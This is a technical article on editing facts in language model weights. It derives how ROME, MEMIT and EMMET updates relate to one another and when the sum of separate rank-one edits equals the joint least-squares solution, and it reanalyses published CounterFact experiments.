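# Editing many facts at once: joint least-squares updates compared with the sum of separate rank-one edits

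## A fact as a key and a value in one weight matrix

Knowledge editing changes particular facts in a trained language model by altering some of its weights directly, without further training on text. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced one of the standard methods, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME writes a single fact by adding a rank-one matrix (a column vector times a row vector) to one of the model's weight matrices. To change many facts, one can compute such a matrix for each fact separately and add them up, or solve for one update that serves all the facts together, as the later methods MEMIT and EMMET do. Whether the two approaches produce the same weights depends on how much the facts overlap inside the matrix.

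### The matrix

A transformer language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, the hidden state, for each token. Every layer adds two things to that vector. Its attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, adds something it computes from the token's own state:

m = W0 σ(W_in γ(h))

Here h is the hidden state after attention's output has been added, γ is a normalisation, W_in expands the state into a longer vector, σ is a nonlinearity applied to each entry separately, and W0 is the output matrix, which maps the result back to the state's width. The longer vector is typically four times as wide as the state, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used in many editing experiments,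 the longer vector has 6,400 entries and the state has 1,600. An edit changes only W0. The input to W0 is the key k, whose dimension is d_k (6,400 in GPT-2 XL), and its output is the value v. These are different from the "keys" and "values" of attention.

The names "key" and "value" come from the idea of using a matrix as an associative memory, which Anderson and Kohonen described independently in 1972. If the columns of K are keys and the columns of V are the outputs that should go with them, the memory is the matrix W that minimizes the squared error between W K and V. Multiplying W by a stored key then returns roughly the value stored with it. ROME treats W0 as a memory of this kind. The idea doesn't require a transformer, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same update to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

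The earlier paper *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) treats each inner neuron of the MLP as a memory cell with its own key and value. ROME instead treats the whole inner vector as one key, so a fact corresponds to a direction in a 6,400-dimensional space rather than to a single neuron. Two such directions can overlap to any degree, and this overlap is the initial source of the problems with making many edits.

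### From a fact to k, v and r

A fact in this literature is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, city, Seattle). Suppose an edit should replace Seattle with Paris.

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit by experiment. They added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowers the probability of the right answer, then restored one internal state at a time and measured how much of the probability came back. Across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject had a strong effect. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered 6.6 percentage points on average at the peak, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They therefore edit one middle layer, the 18th in GPT-2 XL, and take the key at the last subject token. In an example from *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025), the last token of the subject "Chrome" is "rome".

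The state at that token also depends on the text before the subject. To get a key that works in many contexts, Meng and colleagues put random prefixes before the subject and average the resulting inputs to W0. Their main text gives 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but their implementation appendix gives 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. Leaving the prefixes out lowered the overall score from 89.2 to 86.1, while tripling their number changed nothing, so the exact number seems to matter little. This method doesn't use the relation, so two facts about the same subject get the same key.

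The value encodes the relation and the new object. ROME uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes "Paris" a likely continuation of the prompt when it replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token. A second term in the loss penalises changes in what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains the same kind of thing. The search runs for at most 20 steps, during which the model's weights stay fixed. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tried a shortcut, replacing the optimised value with the direction from which the model reads out the target word. The shortcut brought the target into the top ten predictions and raised held-out loss by 0.068 nats, while the optimised value brought it to first place and raised the loss by 0.611 nats.

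With k and v in hand, the residual is

r = v − W0 k,

the difference between the output the edit wants at this key and the output the matrix gives now. Any update Δ that installs the fact exactly has to satisfy Δ k = r.

### The keys an edit should leave alone

That condition fixes Δ in one direction out of 6,400 and leaves it free in all the others, so something else has to choose among the candidates. Let the columns of K0 be the keys whose outputs should stay as they are, and define the key covariance

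C = K0 K0^T.

(Strictly this is an uncentred second-moment matrix, since nobody subtracts the mean.) An update changes the outputs for the preserved keys by Δ K0, and the total squared change is

‖Δ K0‖² = tr(Δ C Δ^T).

So C contains everything about the preserved keys that the squared error depends on, and the individual keys can go once C is there.

K0 itself is unavailable because training leaves no list of stored keys, as Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, the paper that introduced MEMIT. They assume that a random sample of the layer's inputs can stand in for it. The ROME paper does the same by running Wikipedia articles through the model and collecting the key at every token, whether or not the token belongs to a subject. C is therefore estimated from the layer's inputs on ordinary text and gives no special protection to facts.

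It is unclear how large the sample is in practice. The ROME paper gives 100,000 key vectors, whereas *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) gives 44 million tokens for MEMIT. The two figures would agree if the 100,000 were passages of about 440 tokens each. *AnyEdit++* (2026) also lists 100,000 Wikipedia "samples", and *LOKI* (2026) estimates that processing that many for all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B takes about 25 hours on an H200 GPU, which seems too long for 100,000 single tokens. Passages therefore seem the more likely unit. C is invertible if the sample contains d_k linearly independent keys, and either number exceeds that minimum.

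A change of coordinates shows the role of C. If the preserved keys are drawn as dots on a sheet of paper, with the origin in the middle, they form a long cigar, because ordinary text produces keys with much larger components in some directions than in others. Multiplying by C^(-1/2) compresses the sheet along the cigar and stretches it across, until the dots spread equally in every direction. The result is called whitened space, where the covariance of the preserved keys is the identity matrix. This shortens keys that lay along the cigar and lengthens those that pointed across it. It also changes angles, so two keys that looked similar because both had a large component along the cigar may end up perpendicular. *Variational Linear Attention* (2026) describes a related effect in another kind of matrix memory, where an inverse key covariance suppresses new writes along directions that earlier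 keys have used.

### The single edit

ROME's problem is now easy to state. In the form that Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) give it in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, the paper that introduced EMMET, it reads:

minimise ‖W K0 − W0 K0‖² subject to W k = v.

The original paper compares W K0 with the stored values rather than with the current outputs, so it has to assume that training left W0 at the least-squares optimum. Both versions give the same update, but the one above doesn't need that assumption.

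The derivation follows the appendix of the ROME paper, rewritten for Δ = W − W0. The objective is tr(Δ C Δ^T) and the constraint is Δ k = r. With a vector μ of Lagrange multipliers, the function to make stationary is

½ tr(Δ C Δ^T) − μ^T (Δ k − r).

Setting its derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives Δ C = μ k^T, hence Δ = μ k^T C^(-1). Putting this into the constraint gives μ (k^T C^(-1) k) = r, and the bracket is a single number, so

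Δ = r k^T C^(-1) / (k^T C^(-1) k).

Since C is invertible, the objective is strictly convex and this is the only minimum. The result is easy to see in whitened space, where the smallest matrix that sends a given vector to r sends every vector orthogonal to it to zero.

David Bau and colleagues used the direction C^(-1) k before ROME, in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), to edit image generators. Nonlinear steps followed the matrix they edited, so they had to search numerically for the column vector. In an MLP the output matrix comes last, so the column vector has a closed form.

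Two things follow by substitution. The damage to the preserved keys is

‖Δ K0‖² = ‖r‖² / (k^T C^(-1) k),

so for a given residual an edit is cheap when its whitened key is long, that is, when the subject's key points where ordinary text seldom goes. And at any other key x the update adds

Δ x = r (k^T C^(-1) x) / (k^T C^(-1) k).

The edit's output is always a multiple of its residual. For an input x, that multiple depends only on the ratio of the inner product of x and k to the squared length of k, both computed in whitened space.

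In a small example, the two preserved keys are (2, 0) and (0, 1), so C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. W0 is the identity matrix, the edited key is k = (2, 1) and its new value is v = (2, 3). The current output for k is (2, 1), so r = (0, 2). Then C^(-1) k = (0.5, 1) and k^T C^(-1) k = 2. The first row of Δ is zero and the second is (0.5, 1). Replacing C with the identity matrix would change the second row of Δ to (0.8, 0.4). The table compares what the two updates add to the second output at four keys.

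| Key | Role | Change using C | Change ignoring C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | edited | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | preserved | 1 | 1.6 |
| (0, 1) | preserved | 1 | 0.4 |
| (2, −1) | some other subject | 0 | 1.2 |

Both updates install the fact. The squared damage to the preserved keys is 1 + 1 = 2 with C and 2.56 + 0.16 = 2.72 without it. The last row matters more for what follows. The keys (2, 1) and (2, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so they look close in ordinary coordinates. In whitened space they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, so the edit to the first does not affect the second.

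Multiplying C by a positive constant leaves Δ unchanged, because C^(-1) appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. A single ROME edit is therefore the same whether C is a sum over the sample or an average, and a larger sample helps only by giving a better estimate of the relative sizes of C's entries. The scale of C does matter in MEMIT, which weighs C against the new keys.

### How researchers score an edit

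Most of the evidence on these methods comes from two datasets. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper, holds 21,919 records, each asking for a false fact. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It comes with two rephrasings of the prompt and with ten prompts about other organisations that really are in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. Three scores go with it:

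- The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one on the prompt used for the edit.
- The paraphrase score makes the same comparison on the rephrased prompts.
- The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about the related subjects on which the true object is still more probable than the new one.

A combined score takes the harmonic mean of the efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores. On GPT-2 XL, with 7,500 test records, ROME scored 100.0, 96.4 and 75.4 on these three measures. The unedited model scored 22.2, 24.7 and 78.1, so ROME's neighbourhood score is close to that of the unedited model.

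The other dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions with true answers, such as the year the Panzer 58 was commissioned. Its efficacy and paraphrase tests are stricter than CounterFact's because the right answer has to be the model's top prediction. Its test for side effects is weaker because it uses a question about a randomly chosen unrelated fact, which seldom lies near the edited one. In the ROME paper's comparison, every editor scored between 23.2 and 24.9 on this test, against 24.2 for the unedited model. CounterFact uses neighbours chosen because their keys are likely to be close to the subject's. Plain fine-tuning, which shows little sign of side effects on zsRE, drops to 40.4 on CounterFact's neighbourhood score.

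The CounterFact scores are coarse in a different way. They depend only on which of two objects is more probable, not by how much, so an edit that delivers only part of its residual can still count as a full success. Two noticeably different update matrices can therefore get similar scores.

Suppose we have n facts, each with its own key and residual, and compute a ROME update for each from the unedited W0. Each update adds exactly the required residual at its own key. At each of the other n − 1 keys, it adds a multiple of that same residual, which is zero only if the two keys are perpendicular in whitened space. Is adding the n updates the same as solving for all the facts together?

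## Solving many edits jointly: exact constraints and least squares

The literature has two methods for solving many edits jointly. EMMET requires the new matrix to return every new value exactly. MEMIT minimises the squared error on the new values plus the squared change on the preserved keys, so it allows a small error on each fact. The two solutions are the same formula with one number changed, although in their published forms EMMET inverts an n × n matrix (for n edits) and MEMIT inverts a d_k × d_k one. That number affects how to interpret experiments that compare the two methods.

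Throughout, the n edited keys are the columns of K and their residuals are the columns of R.

### Exact constraints

Gupta and colleagues extend ROME's problem to a batch by giving it one constraint per fact:

minimise ‖Δ K0‖² subject to Δ K = R.

The derivation follows the single-edit case. Each fact gets its own vector of Lagrange multipliers, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix M. The function to make stationary is

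½ tr(Δ C Δ^T) − tr(M^T (Δ K − R)).

Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives Δ C = M K^T, so Δ = M K^T C^(-1). Putting this into the constraint gives M (K^T C^(-1) K) = R. The bracket is the overlap matrix G. Its diagonal entry G_ii is the squared length of key i in whitened space, and G_ij is the inner product of keys i and j there. If G has an inverse, then M = R G^(-1) and

Δ = R G^(-1) K^T C^(-1).

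For a single edit, G is the number k^T C^(-1) k and this is ROME's update.

Applying Δ to an input x shows what G^(-1) does. The product K^T C^(-1) x lists the overlaps of x with the n edited keys in whitened space, and G^(-1) turns these overlaps into weights on the n residuals. If x is the edited key k_j, the overlaps form column j of G, which G^(-1) turns into a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The output is therefore r_j, with no contribution from the other edits, however much the keys overlap.

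This can be expensive. Substituting Δ into the objective gives the damage to the preserved keys (a derivation by the same algebra as before):

‖Δ K0‖² = tr(R G^(-1) R^T).

When two keys are nearly identical in whitened space, G has an eigenvalue near zero, so G^(-1) has a very large one. The damage grows with that large eigenvalue unless the two facts also require nearly the same residual.

EMMET dates from 2024, but its formula had already been used for images in 2022. In *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to generate new concepts, such as a particular pet cat, from as few as four pictures each. They changed only the matrices that map text features into the model's cross-attention layers. To merge concepts tuned separately, they solved for one matrix that gives each concept's words the same outputs as that concept's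 own tuned matrix, while changing the outputs for about 1,000 random captions as little as possible. Their closed-form solution is R G^(-1) K^T C^(-1) with the matrices transposed. The merge takes about 2 seconds. Averaged over five pairs of concepts, the merged models scored 0.800 for agreement with the text and 0.695 for resemblance to the example pictures, against 0.801 and 0.706 for models trained on both concepts at once. Kumari and colleagues note that the formula requires a solution to exist, which becomes a real restriction with thousands of edits.

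### Least squares

MEMIT puts the new facts into the objective instead. In the form that Gupta and colleagues give it, rewritten for Δ, the problem is

minimise λ ‖Δ K0‖² + ‖Δ K − R‖².

The preservation weight λ sets how much a change on the old keys costs relative to a miss on the new ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives the normal equations of this least-squares problem,

λ Δ C + (Δ K − R) K^T = 0,

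and collecting the terms in Δ gives

Δ = R K^T (λC + K K^T)^(-1).

The inverse exists for every positive λ, because λC is positive definite and remains so when K K^T is added. MEMIT can therefore compute an update for any batch, even one whose facts contradict each other.

Meng and colleagues reach the same formula with a slightly longer derivation. They combine the old and new keys in one least-squares problem, write its normal equations in block form, and subtract the equation that W0 would satisfy if training had left it optimal for the old keys.

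The effect of λ depends on how C is scaled. Meng and colleagues multiply λ by the average of k k^T over sampled keys and give 15,000 as a typical value. If C is instead the sum over N keys, the same update requires λ = 15,000/N, which is 0.15 for a sample of 100,000 and about 0.00034 for 44 million. Since 15,000 times the average equals the sum for 15,000 typical keys, the old knowledge has the weight of 15,000 keys in the objective, regardless of how many keys were sampled. A batch of 10,000 edits therefore has a comparable weight.

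Both methods need C or C^(-1), and estimating C is the slow part. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* reports that estimating C on one GPU takes 36 hours for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and about 40 hours for Llama-2-7B. It also reports that a very small fraction of the sample would be enough for ROME, MEMIT and EMMET.

### The identity that links them

For every λ > 0,

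K^T (λC + K K^T)^(-1) = (λI + G)^(-1) K^T C^(-1).

The proof takes one line. Multiply out (λI + G) K^T with G = K^T C^(-1) K:

(λI + G) K^T = λK^T + K^T C^(-1) K K^T = K^T C^(-1) (λC + K K^T).

Then multiply by (λI + G)^(-1) on the left and by (λC + K K^T)^(-1) on the right. Both inverses exist, because G has no negative eigenvalues. MEMIT's update is therefore

Δ = R (λI + G)^(-1) K^T C^(-1),

which is EMMET's with λ added to every diagonal entry of G.

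Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, state this identity as a special case of the Woodbury formula, a standard rule for inverting a matrix plus a low-rank term. They weight the new facts as well as the old keys, so only the ratio of the two weights matters, and show that MEMIT's update approaches ROME's and EMMET's as the weight on the new facts goes to infinity. They also consider an infinite weight on the old keys, which confines the update to directions orthogonal to every old key. If C is invertible, as the formulas here assume, no such directions exist and the update shrinks to zero.

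Once C^(-1) is available, the identity also lets us compute a batch of 100 edits in GPT-2 XL by solving a 100 × 100 system instead of a 6,400 × 6,400 one. For batches of more than 6,400 edits, the 6,400 × 6,400 system is the smaller of the two.

For one edit, the identity gives

Δ = r k^T C^(-1) / (λ + k^T C^(-1) k).

This is ROME's matrix multiplied by g/(λ + g), where g = k^T C^(-1) k. The factor is below 1, so MEMIT adds only that share of the residual at the edited key, and it scales down ROME's changes at all other keys by the same factor. In the small example of the previous section, g was 2, so MEMIT makes 95 percent of the edit when λ = 0.1 and two thirds when λ = 1.

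If C is the average of k k^T over the sampled keys, then the average of g = k^T C^(-1) k over those keys is the trace of the identity matrix, which is d_k. A typical key in GPT-2 XL therefore has g of roughly 6,400, and with λ = 15,000 MEMIT would deliver only about 30 percent of its residual. But an edited subject's key may not be typical. If it points in a direction that is rare among keys from ordinary text, g is larger and MEMIT delivers nearly all of the residual.

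With several edits, the same shrinkage applies separately along each eigenvector of G. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue g, MEMIT delivers the share g/(λ + g) of the corresponding mixture of residuals. Suppose two keys have length 1 in whitened space and an inner product of 0.99. The eigenvalues of G are then 1.99, for the part the two residuals have in common, and 0.01, for their difference. EMMET has to deliver the difference in full, which by itself adds 50 ‖r1 − r2‖² to the damage to the preserved keys. With λ = 0.1, MEMIT delivers 95 percent of the common part and 9 percent of the difference, and the damage from the difference falls to about 0.41 ‖r1 − r2‖². Each key then receives about 0.52 of its own residual and 0.43 of the other's. The two facts therefore get nearly the same update, which limits the damage to the preserved keys but may leave both facts wrong.

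For the same C and the same residuals, the least-squares update never does more damage to the preserved keys than the exact update. MEMIT's solution minimises the squared miss plus λ times the damage. EMMET's solution has no miss, so its total is λ times its damage, and MEMIT's total can't exceed that. Since the squared miss is never negative, MEMIT's damage can't exceed EMMET's.

### When G can be inverted

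G has an inverse exactly when the edited keys are linearly independent. If some combination of the columns of K is zero, the same combination of the columns of G is zero. The converse holds because C^(-1) is positive definite.

Two facts about the same subject have the same key, so K has two equal columns and its columns are not independent. If the facts also have different residuals, no Δ can satisfy both constraints, because a matrix can't return two different outputs for the same input. MEMIT still produces an update. By the formula above, the update's output at the shared key is (r1 + r2) g/(λ + 2g), which is close to the mean of the two residuals when λ is small.

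The other limit is the number of dimensions. A space of 6,400 dimensions holds at most 6,400 independent keys. With that many, the constraints fix every entry of Δ, and C no longer affects the result. Gupta and colleagues ran batches of 10,000 edits on GPT-2 XL, for which G is a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix of rank at most 6,400, so at least 3,600 of its eigenvalues are zero. The constraints would have a solution only if every row of R lay in a particular subspace of at most 6,400 dimensions, and finding the residuals by separate runs of gradient descent does nothing to ensure this. GPT-J and Llama-2-7B have longer keys, with 16,384 and 11,008 entries, so the keys in a batch of 10,000 can still be independent in those models.

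To meet the condition, Gupta and colleagues suggest checking a batch for dependent keys and removing the facts concerned, which at 10,000 edits on GPT-2 XL would mean removing at least 3,600. They report that invertibility caused no trouble in practice, but that G was often ill-conditioned, meaning that the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest was so high that computing the inverse produced large numerical errors. At the largest batch size, non-invertibility and ill-conditioning may be the same problem, because rounding turns eigenvalues that should be zero into very small ones. To reduce the errors, they replace G with G + αI, using α = 0.1, which they chose after trying several values over different batch sizes.

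Adding αI makes the matrix invertible for any batch, and the 10,000-edit batch on GPT-2 XL cannot be computed without it. The result does not solve the constrained problem, which has no solution for that batch.

If the 10,000 keys span the whole key space, K K^T is invertible, and the update tends to R K^T (K K^T)^(-1) as α and the added diagonal go to zero. C drops out again, leaving an ordinary regression on the new facts that gives the preserved keys no protection. At this batch size, the added diagonal is therefore also the only term that keeps the old knowledge in the objective.

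### What the added diagonal does to EMMET

EMMET as Gupta and colleagues ran it computes

Δ = R (αI + G)^(-1) K^T C^(-1).

By the identity, this is MEMIT's update with preservation weight α, so the batch method with "equality constraints" is a least-squares method as run. This follows exactly from two published formulas, but the size of the equivalent weight depends on how the computation scales C.

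Suppose the program multiplies C by some number s before it forms G. Then G becomes G/s, C^(-1) becomes C^(-1)/s, and the update is

R (αI + G/s)^(-1) K^T C^(-1)/s = R (αsI + G)^(-1) K^T C^(-1).

So the equivalent preservation weight, relative to the unscaled C, is αs. When α = 0, s cancels, so weighting the preservation term has no effect when the constraints are exact.

We can test this algebra against an experiment in the appendix of the EMMET paper, where Gupta and colleagues varied the weight on the preservation term for both EMMET and MEMIT. On all three models, the methods reached the same peak score, but MEMIT reached it at a lower weight. They attribute this to EMMET's stronger constraint, which they think needs a larger weight to preserve the model equally well. With an exact constraint, however, changing the weight would not have affected the result.

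The added diagonal explains the finding better. EMMET's formula has no preservation weight, so the natural place to add one is as a factor on C, as in MEMIT. If the code applies it there, then s is the weight, and EMMET at weight s computes the same matrix as MEMIT at weight 0.1 s. EMMET should therefore reach the same peak at ten times MEMIT's weight. The equal peaks and the direction of the shift are consistent with this. The factor of ten is a more specific prediction, and it depends on the assumption about the code. Anyone with the program could test it without scoring a model, by running EMMET at ten times MEMIT's weight with the same keys and residuals and checking whether the two update matrices agree up to rounding.

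### The single-layer experiments of 2024

MEMIT normally spreads its update over several layers, while ROME edits one. To compare only the objectives, Gupta and colleagues ran both methods on just layer 17 (counting from zero) in GPT-2 XL and just layer 5 in GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. They edited 1,000 random CounterFact facts one at a time. For ROME they used r-ROME, a variant that avoids the sudden collapses the original sometimes causes.

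| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 97.9 | 75.31 | 89.57 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 100.0 | 97.85 | 75.21 | 89.51 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 100.0 | 97.25 | 81.94 | 92.34 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 100.0 | 97.05 | 82.06 | 92.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 100.0 | 96.7 | 80.79 | 91.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 99.6 | 91.7 | 82.83 | 90.86 |

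ROME has no added diagonal, so its constraint is exact. For a single edit with the same key and residual, the two updates differ only by the factor g/(λ + g), and the scores look consistent with that. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the two methods score almost the same. On Llama-2-7B, MEMIT scores lower on the edited fact and its rephrasings and higher on the neighbours, as a scaled-down copy of ROME's update would. The difference is clearer in the paraphrase magnitude, which measures the size of the probability gap between the new and old objects, not only its sign. It falls from 68.65 with ROME to 57.8 with MEMIT. On GPT-2 XL it is 71.74 for both. Either the edited keys there have a g far above λ, or a reduced residual is enough to change the answer, but these scores can't distinguish the two cases.

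For batches, Gupta and colleagues compared EMMET with MEMIT on the same three models, using batches of 4 to 10,000 random facts from a version of CounterFact without conflicting requests. They ran 25 batches at the smallest size, but only two of 4,096 and one of 10,000. When edits were made to one layer, the two methods scored almost identically on every measure, with MEMIT slightly ahead on Llama-2-7B. Results on zsRE questions were similar.

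With either method, a single layer can hold only a limited number of edits. MEMIT edited successfully in batches of up to 1,024 facts on GPT-2 XL, 4,096 on GPT-J and 256 on Llama-2-7B. All three numbers are far below the key dimension, so performance falls well before the keys have to become linearly dependent. The dimension also doesn't explain the differences between models, since Llama-2-7B has longer keys than GPT-2 XL but reached its limit at a quarter of the batch size. The spread of G's eigenvalues seems a more likely explanation than their number, although this experiment didn't measure it.

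Gupta and colleagues built EMMET, a batch method with exact constraints, because earlier work had found that editing degrades a model's general abilities, and they suspected MEMIT's approximate fit was the cause. They thought an exact method might preserve other knowledge. They tested this on Llama-2-7B with four tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding: sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection, natural language inference and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Across five independent batches of 256 edits, EMMET and MEMIT degraded the model to a similar extent.

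The hypothesis was unlikely to hold in this form. By the inequality proved above, exact constraints do at least as much damage as least squares when damage is measured by the squared change to the preserved keys. GLUE scores measure something broader, so the inequality doesn't determine which method should score better. The experiment couldn't determine this either, because both programs solved least-squares problems.

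Gupta and colleagues explain the similarity differently. An edit's key is an average over contexts, so it only approximates the vector the model produces when a prompt mentions the subject. They argue that forcing the matrix to return exactly v for this approximate key therefore does not make the edit more accurate on real prompts. They add that editing methods built on this objective may be near the limit of what they can do.

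The argument about averaged keys is plausible and may well help explain the single edits, where ROME's constraint was exact and the scores still barely changed on two of the three models. It isn't needed to explain the batch results, where the similarity follows from the algebra and would have appeared even if every key had been perfect. Testing the averaged-key explanation on batches would require an exact solution, for example on 256 facts with independent keys, with α reduced towards zero and enough numerical precision to invert G. If the paraphrase scores stayed flat while the error at the edited keys vanished, that would support Gupta and colleagues' account. If the scores fell, the most likely cause would be the small eigenvalues of G, since they determine how large a weight change an exact fit requires.

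## When the sum of separate edits equals the joint solution

Adding up n ROME updates, each computed from the unedited weights, gives

Δ_sum = Σ_i r_i k_i^T C^(-1) / G_ii,

since the denominator of each update, k_i^T C^(-1) k_i, is the diagonal entry G_ii of the overlap matrix. Let D be the matrix with the diagonal of G and zeros elsewhere. Then

Δ_sum = R D^(-1) K^T C^(-1).

EMMET's joint solution is

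Δ_joint = R G^(-1) K^T C^(-1),

so only the middle matrix differs. The sum divides each residual by the squared whitened length of its own key, and the other keys play no part. The joint solution uses every overlap. If no two keys overlap, G equals D and the two updates are the same. They can also be the same when keys do overlap, provided the residuals happen to fit, so the exact condition has to involve both.

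### What the sum adds at each edited key

The product K^T C^(-1) k_j is column j of G. Applying the sum to key k_j therefore gives

Δ_sum k_j = r_j + Σ_(i≠j) p_ij r_i, where p_ij = G_ij / G_ii.

The first term is the intended change for fact j. The second is the crosstalk at key j, the sum of the other edits' contributions there. The overlap coefficient p_ij is the share of edit i's residual that appears at key j.

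Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) define the same coefficient in *Knowledge in Superposition* and interpret p = 0 as orthogonality in whitened space. They derive it for sequential edits, where only later edits can disturb an earlier one. In the sum, every update is computed from W0, so order doesn't matter and each key receives crosstalk from all n − 1 other edits.

The coefficient isn't symmetric. Suppose two keys point the same way in whitened space and the second is three times as long as the first. The edit for the first key then adds three times its residual at the second, while the edit for the second adds a third of its residual at the first. A long whitened key lets a subject be edited with a small weight change, but it also leaves the subject more exposed to other edits. The product p_ij p_ji is symmetric and equals the squared cosine of the angle between the two keys in whitened space.

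Hu and colleagues describe keys as more similar when p approaches 1, which is right if the keys have about the same whitened length. In general, p_ij = 1 only means that the component of k_j along k_i is as long as k_i. For example, the whitened keys (1, 0) and (1, 5) have p_12 = 1 although the angle between them is 79 degrees, and p_21 is 1/26.

### The condition for equality

For linearly independent keys, the sum equals the exact joint solution if and only if the crosstalk is zero at every edited key. This follows from the two formulas above in three steps.

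1. Both updates have the form M K^T C^(-1), with M = R D^(-1) for the sum and M = R G^(-1) for the joint solution. Every row of either update is thus a combination of the n rows of K^T C^(-1).
2. Only one update of this form meets all the constraints. Applying M K^T C^(-1) to the edited keys gives M G, so the constraints require M G = R. Independent keys make G invertible, which leaves M = R G^(-1) as the only possibility.
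3. At key j the sum gives r_j plus crosstalk. If the crosstalk is zero everywhere, the sum meets all the constraints, and by step 2 it is the joint solution. If the sum is the joint solution, its output at every key is exactly r_j, so there is no crosstalk.

In GPT-2 XL, the edited matrix has 1,600 × 6,400 entries, a little over ten million. If 100 keys are edited and the sum gives the right output at each of them, it equals the joint solution in every entry, so it does the same damage to the preserved keys. Step 1 is essential because many other matrices also give the right outputs at those 100 keys but do more damage elsewhere. Such matrices can be made by adding to the joint solution any nonzero matrix that sends all 100 keys to zero.

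The columns of R (D^(-1) G − I) give the crosstalk at all n keys. Once C^(-1) is available, it therefore takes little work to check whether the joint update and the sum of separate edits agree for a batch, without computing either one.

For the condition to hold for all possible residuals, G must be diagonal. If r_i is the only nonzero residual, the crosstalk at key j is p_ij r_i, which is zero only if p_ij = 0. The condition also requires a diagonal G for any batch whose actual residuals are linearly independent, because a combination of independent vectors is zero only when all its coefficients are zero. Residuals in GPT-2 XL have 1,600 entries, so a batch of up to 1,600 facts can have independent residuals. If it does, the sum of separate edits equals the joint solution only if every pair of keys is perpendicular in whitened space.

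The sum can equal the joint solution even when the keys are not independent. Suppose two updates of the form M K^T C^(-1) agree at all the edited keys, and let N be the difference of their M matrices. Then N G = 0, so N K^T C^(-1) K N^T = 0. Since C^(-1) is positive definite, K N^T = 0, and the two updates are the same matrix. Whenever the crosstalk is zero, the sum is therefore the least damaging exact solution, even if G has no inverse. Two facts about the same subject can't have zero crosstalk, because they share a key and each receives the whole of the other's residual. The sum adds r1 + r2 at that key, where one fact needs r1 and the other r2.

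### Perpendicular in which space

The condition concerns whitened keys, and ordinary angles can be misleading in both directions. Take three preserved keys, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). They give

C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and C^(-1) = 1/3 × [[2, −1], [−1, 2]].

The keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular in the ordinary sense, but G has 2/3 on its diagonal and −1/3 off it, so both overlap coefficients are −1/2. When the facts are edited separately, each edit subtracts half its residual at the other key. Each fact therefore gets r/2 if both need the same residual r, and 1.5 times the residual it needs if they need opposite ones. Because K is the identity matrix here, the joint solution is Δ = R, while the sum is R times [[1, −1/2], [−1/2, 1]].

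The negative overlap comes from the third preserved key, (1, 1). An edit that adds r at (1, 0) and nothing at (0, 1) would add all of r at (1, 1). ROME's update lowers the total damage by subtracting r/2 at (0, 1), so that (1, 1) receives only r/2. This is the right compromise while (0, 1) is just one of the keys to preserve, but it causes an error when another edit needs an exact output at (0, 1), because the first edit is computed without that constraint.

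The keys (1, 0) and (1, 2) show the opposite. Their ordinary cosine is 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees. But C^(-1) (1, 2) = (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (1, 0), so the overlap is zero and the sum of the two edits is the joint solution for any residuals.

| Edited keys | Ordinary cosine | p_12 | Sum equals joint solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | −1/2 | no, for nonzero residuals |
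| (1, 0) and (1, 2) | 0.45 | 0 | yes, for any residuals |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | yes, for any residuals |

The last pair consists of eigenvectors of C. If C k_j = μ k_j, then C^(-1) k_j = k_j / μ, so k_i^T C^(-1) k_j is the ordinary inner product divided by μ. Ordinary orthogonality is therefore enough for any pair in which at least one key is an eigenvector of C. It is enough for all pairs when C is a multiple of the identity matrix, because every vector is then an eigenvector. Neither condition is likely in a real layer, where the preserved keys are spread unevenly and nothing makes a subject's key line up with an eigenvector.

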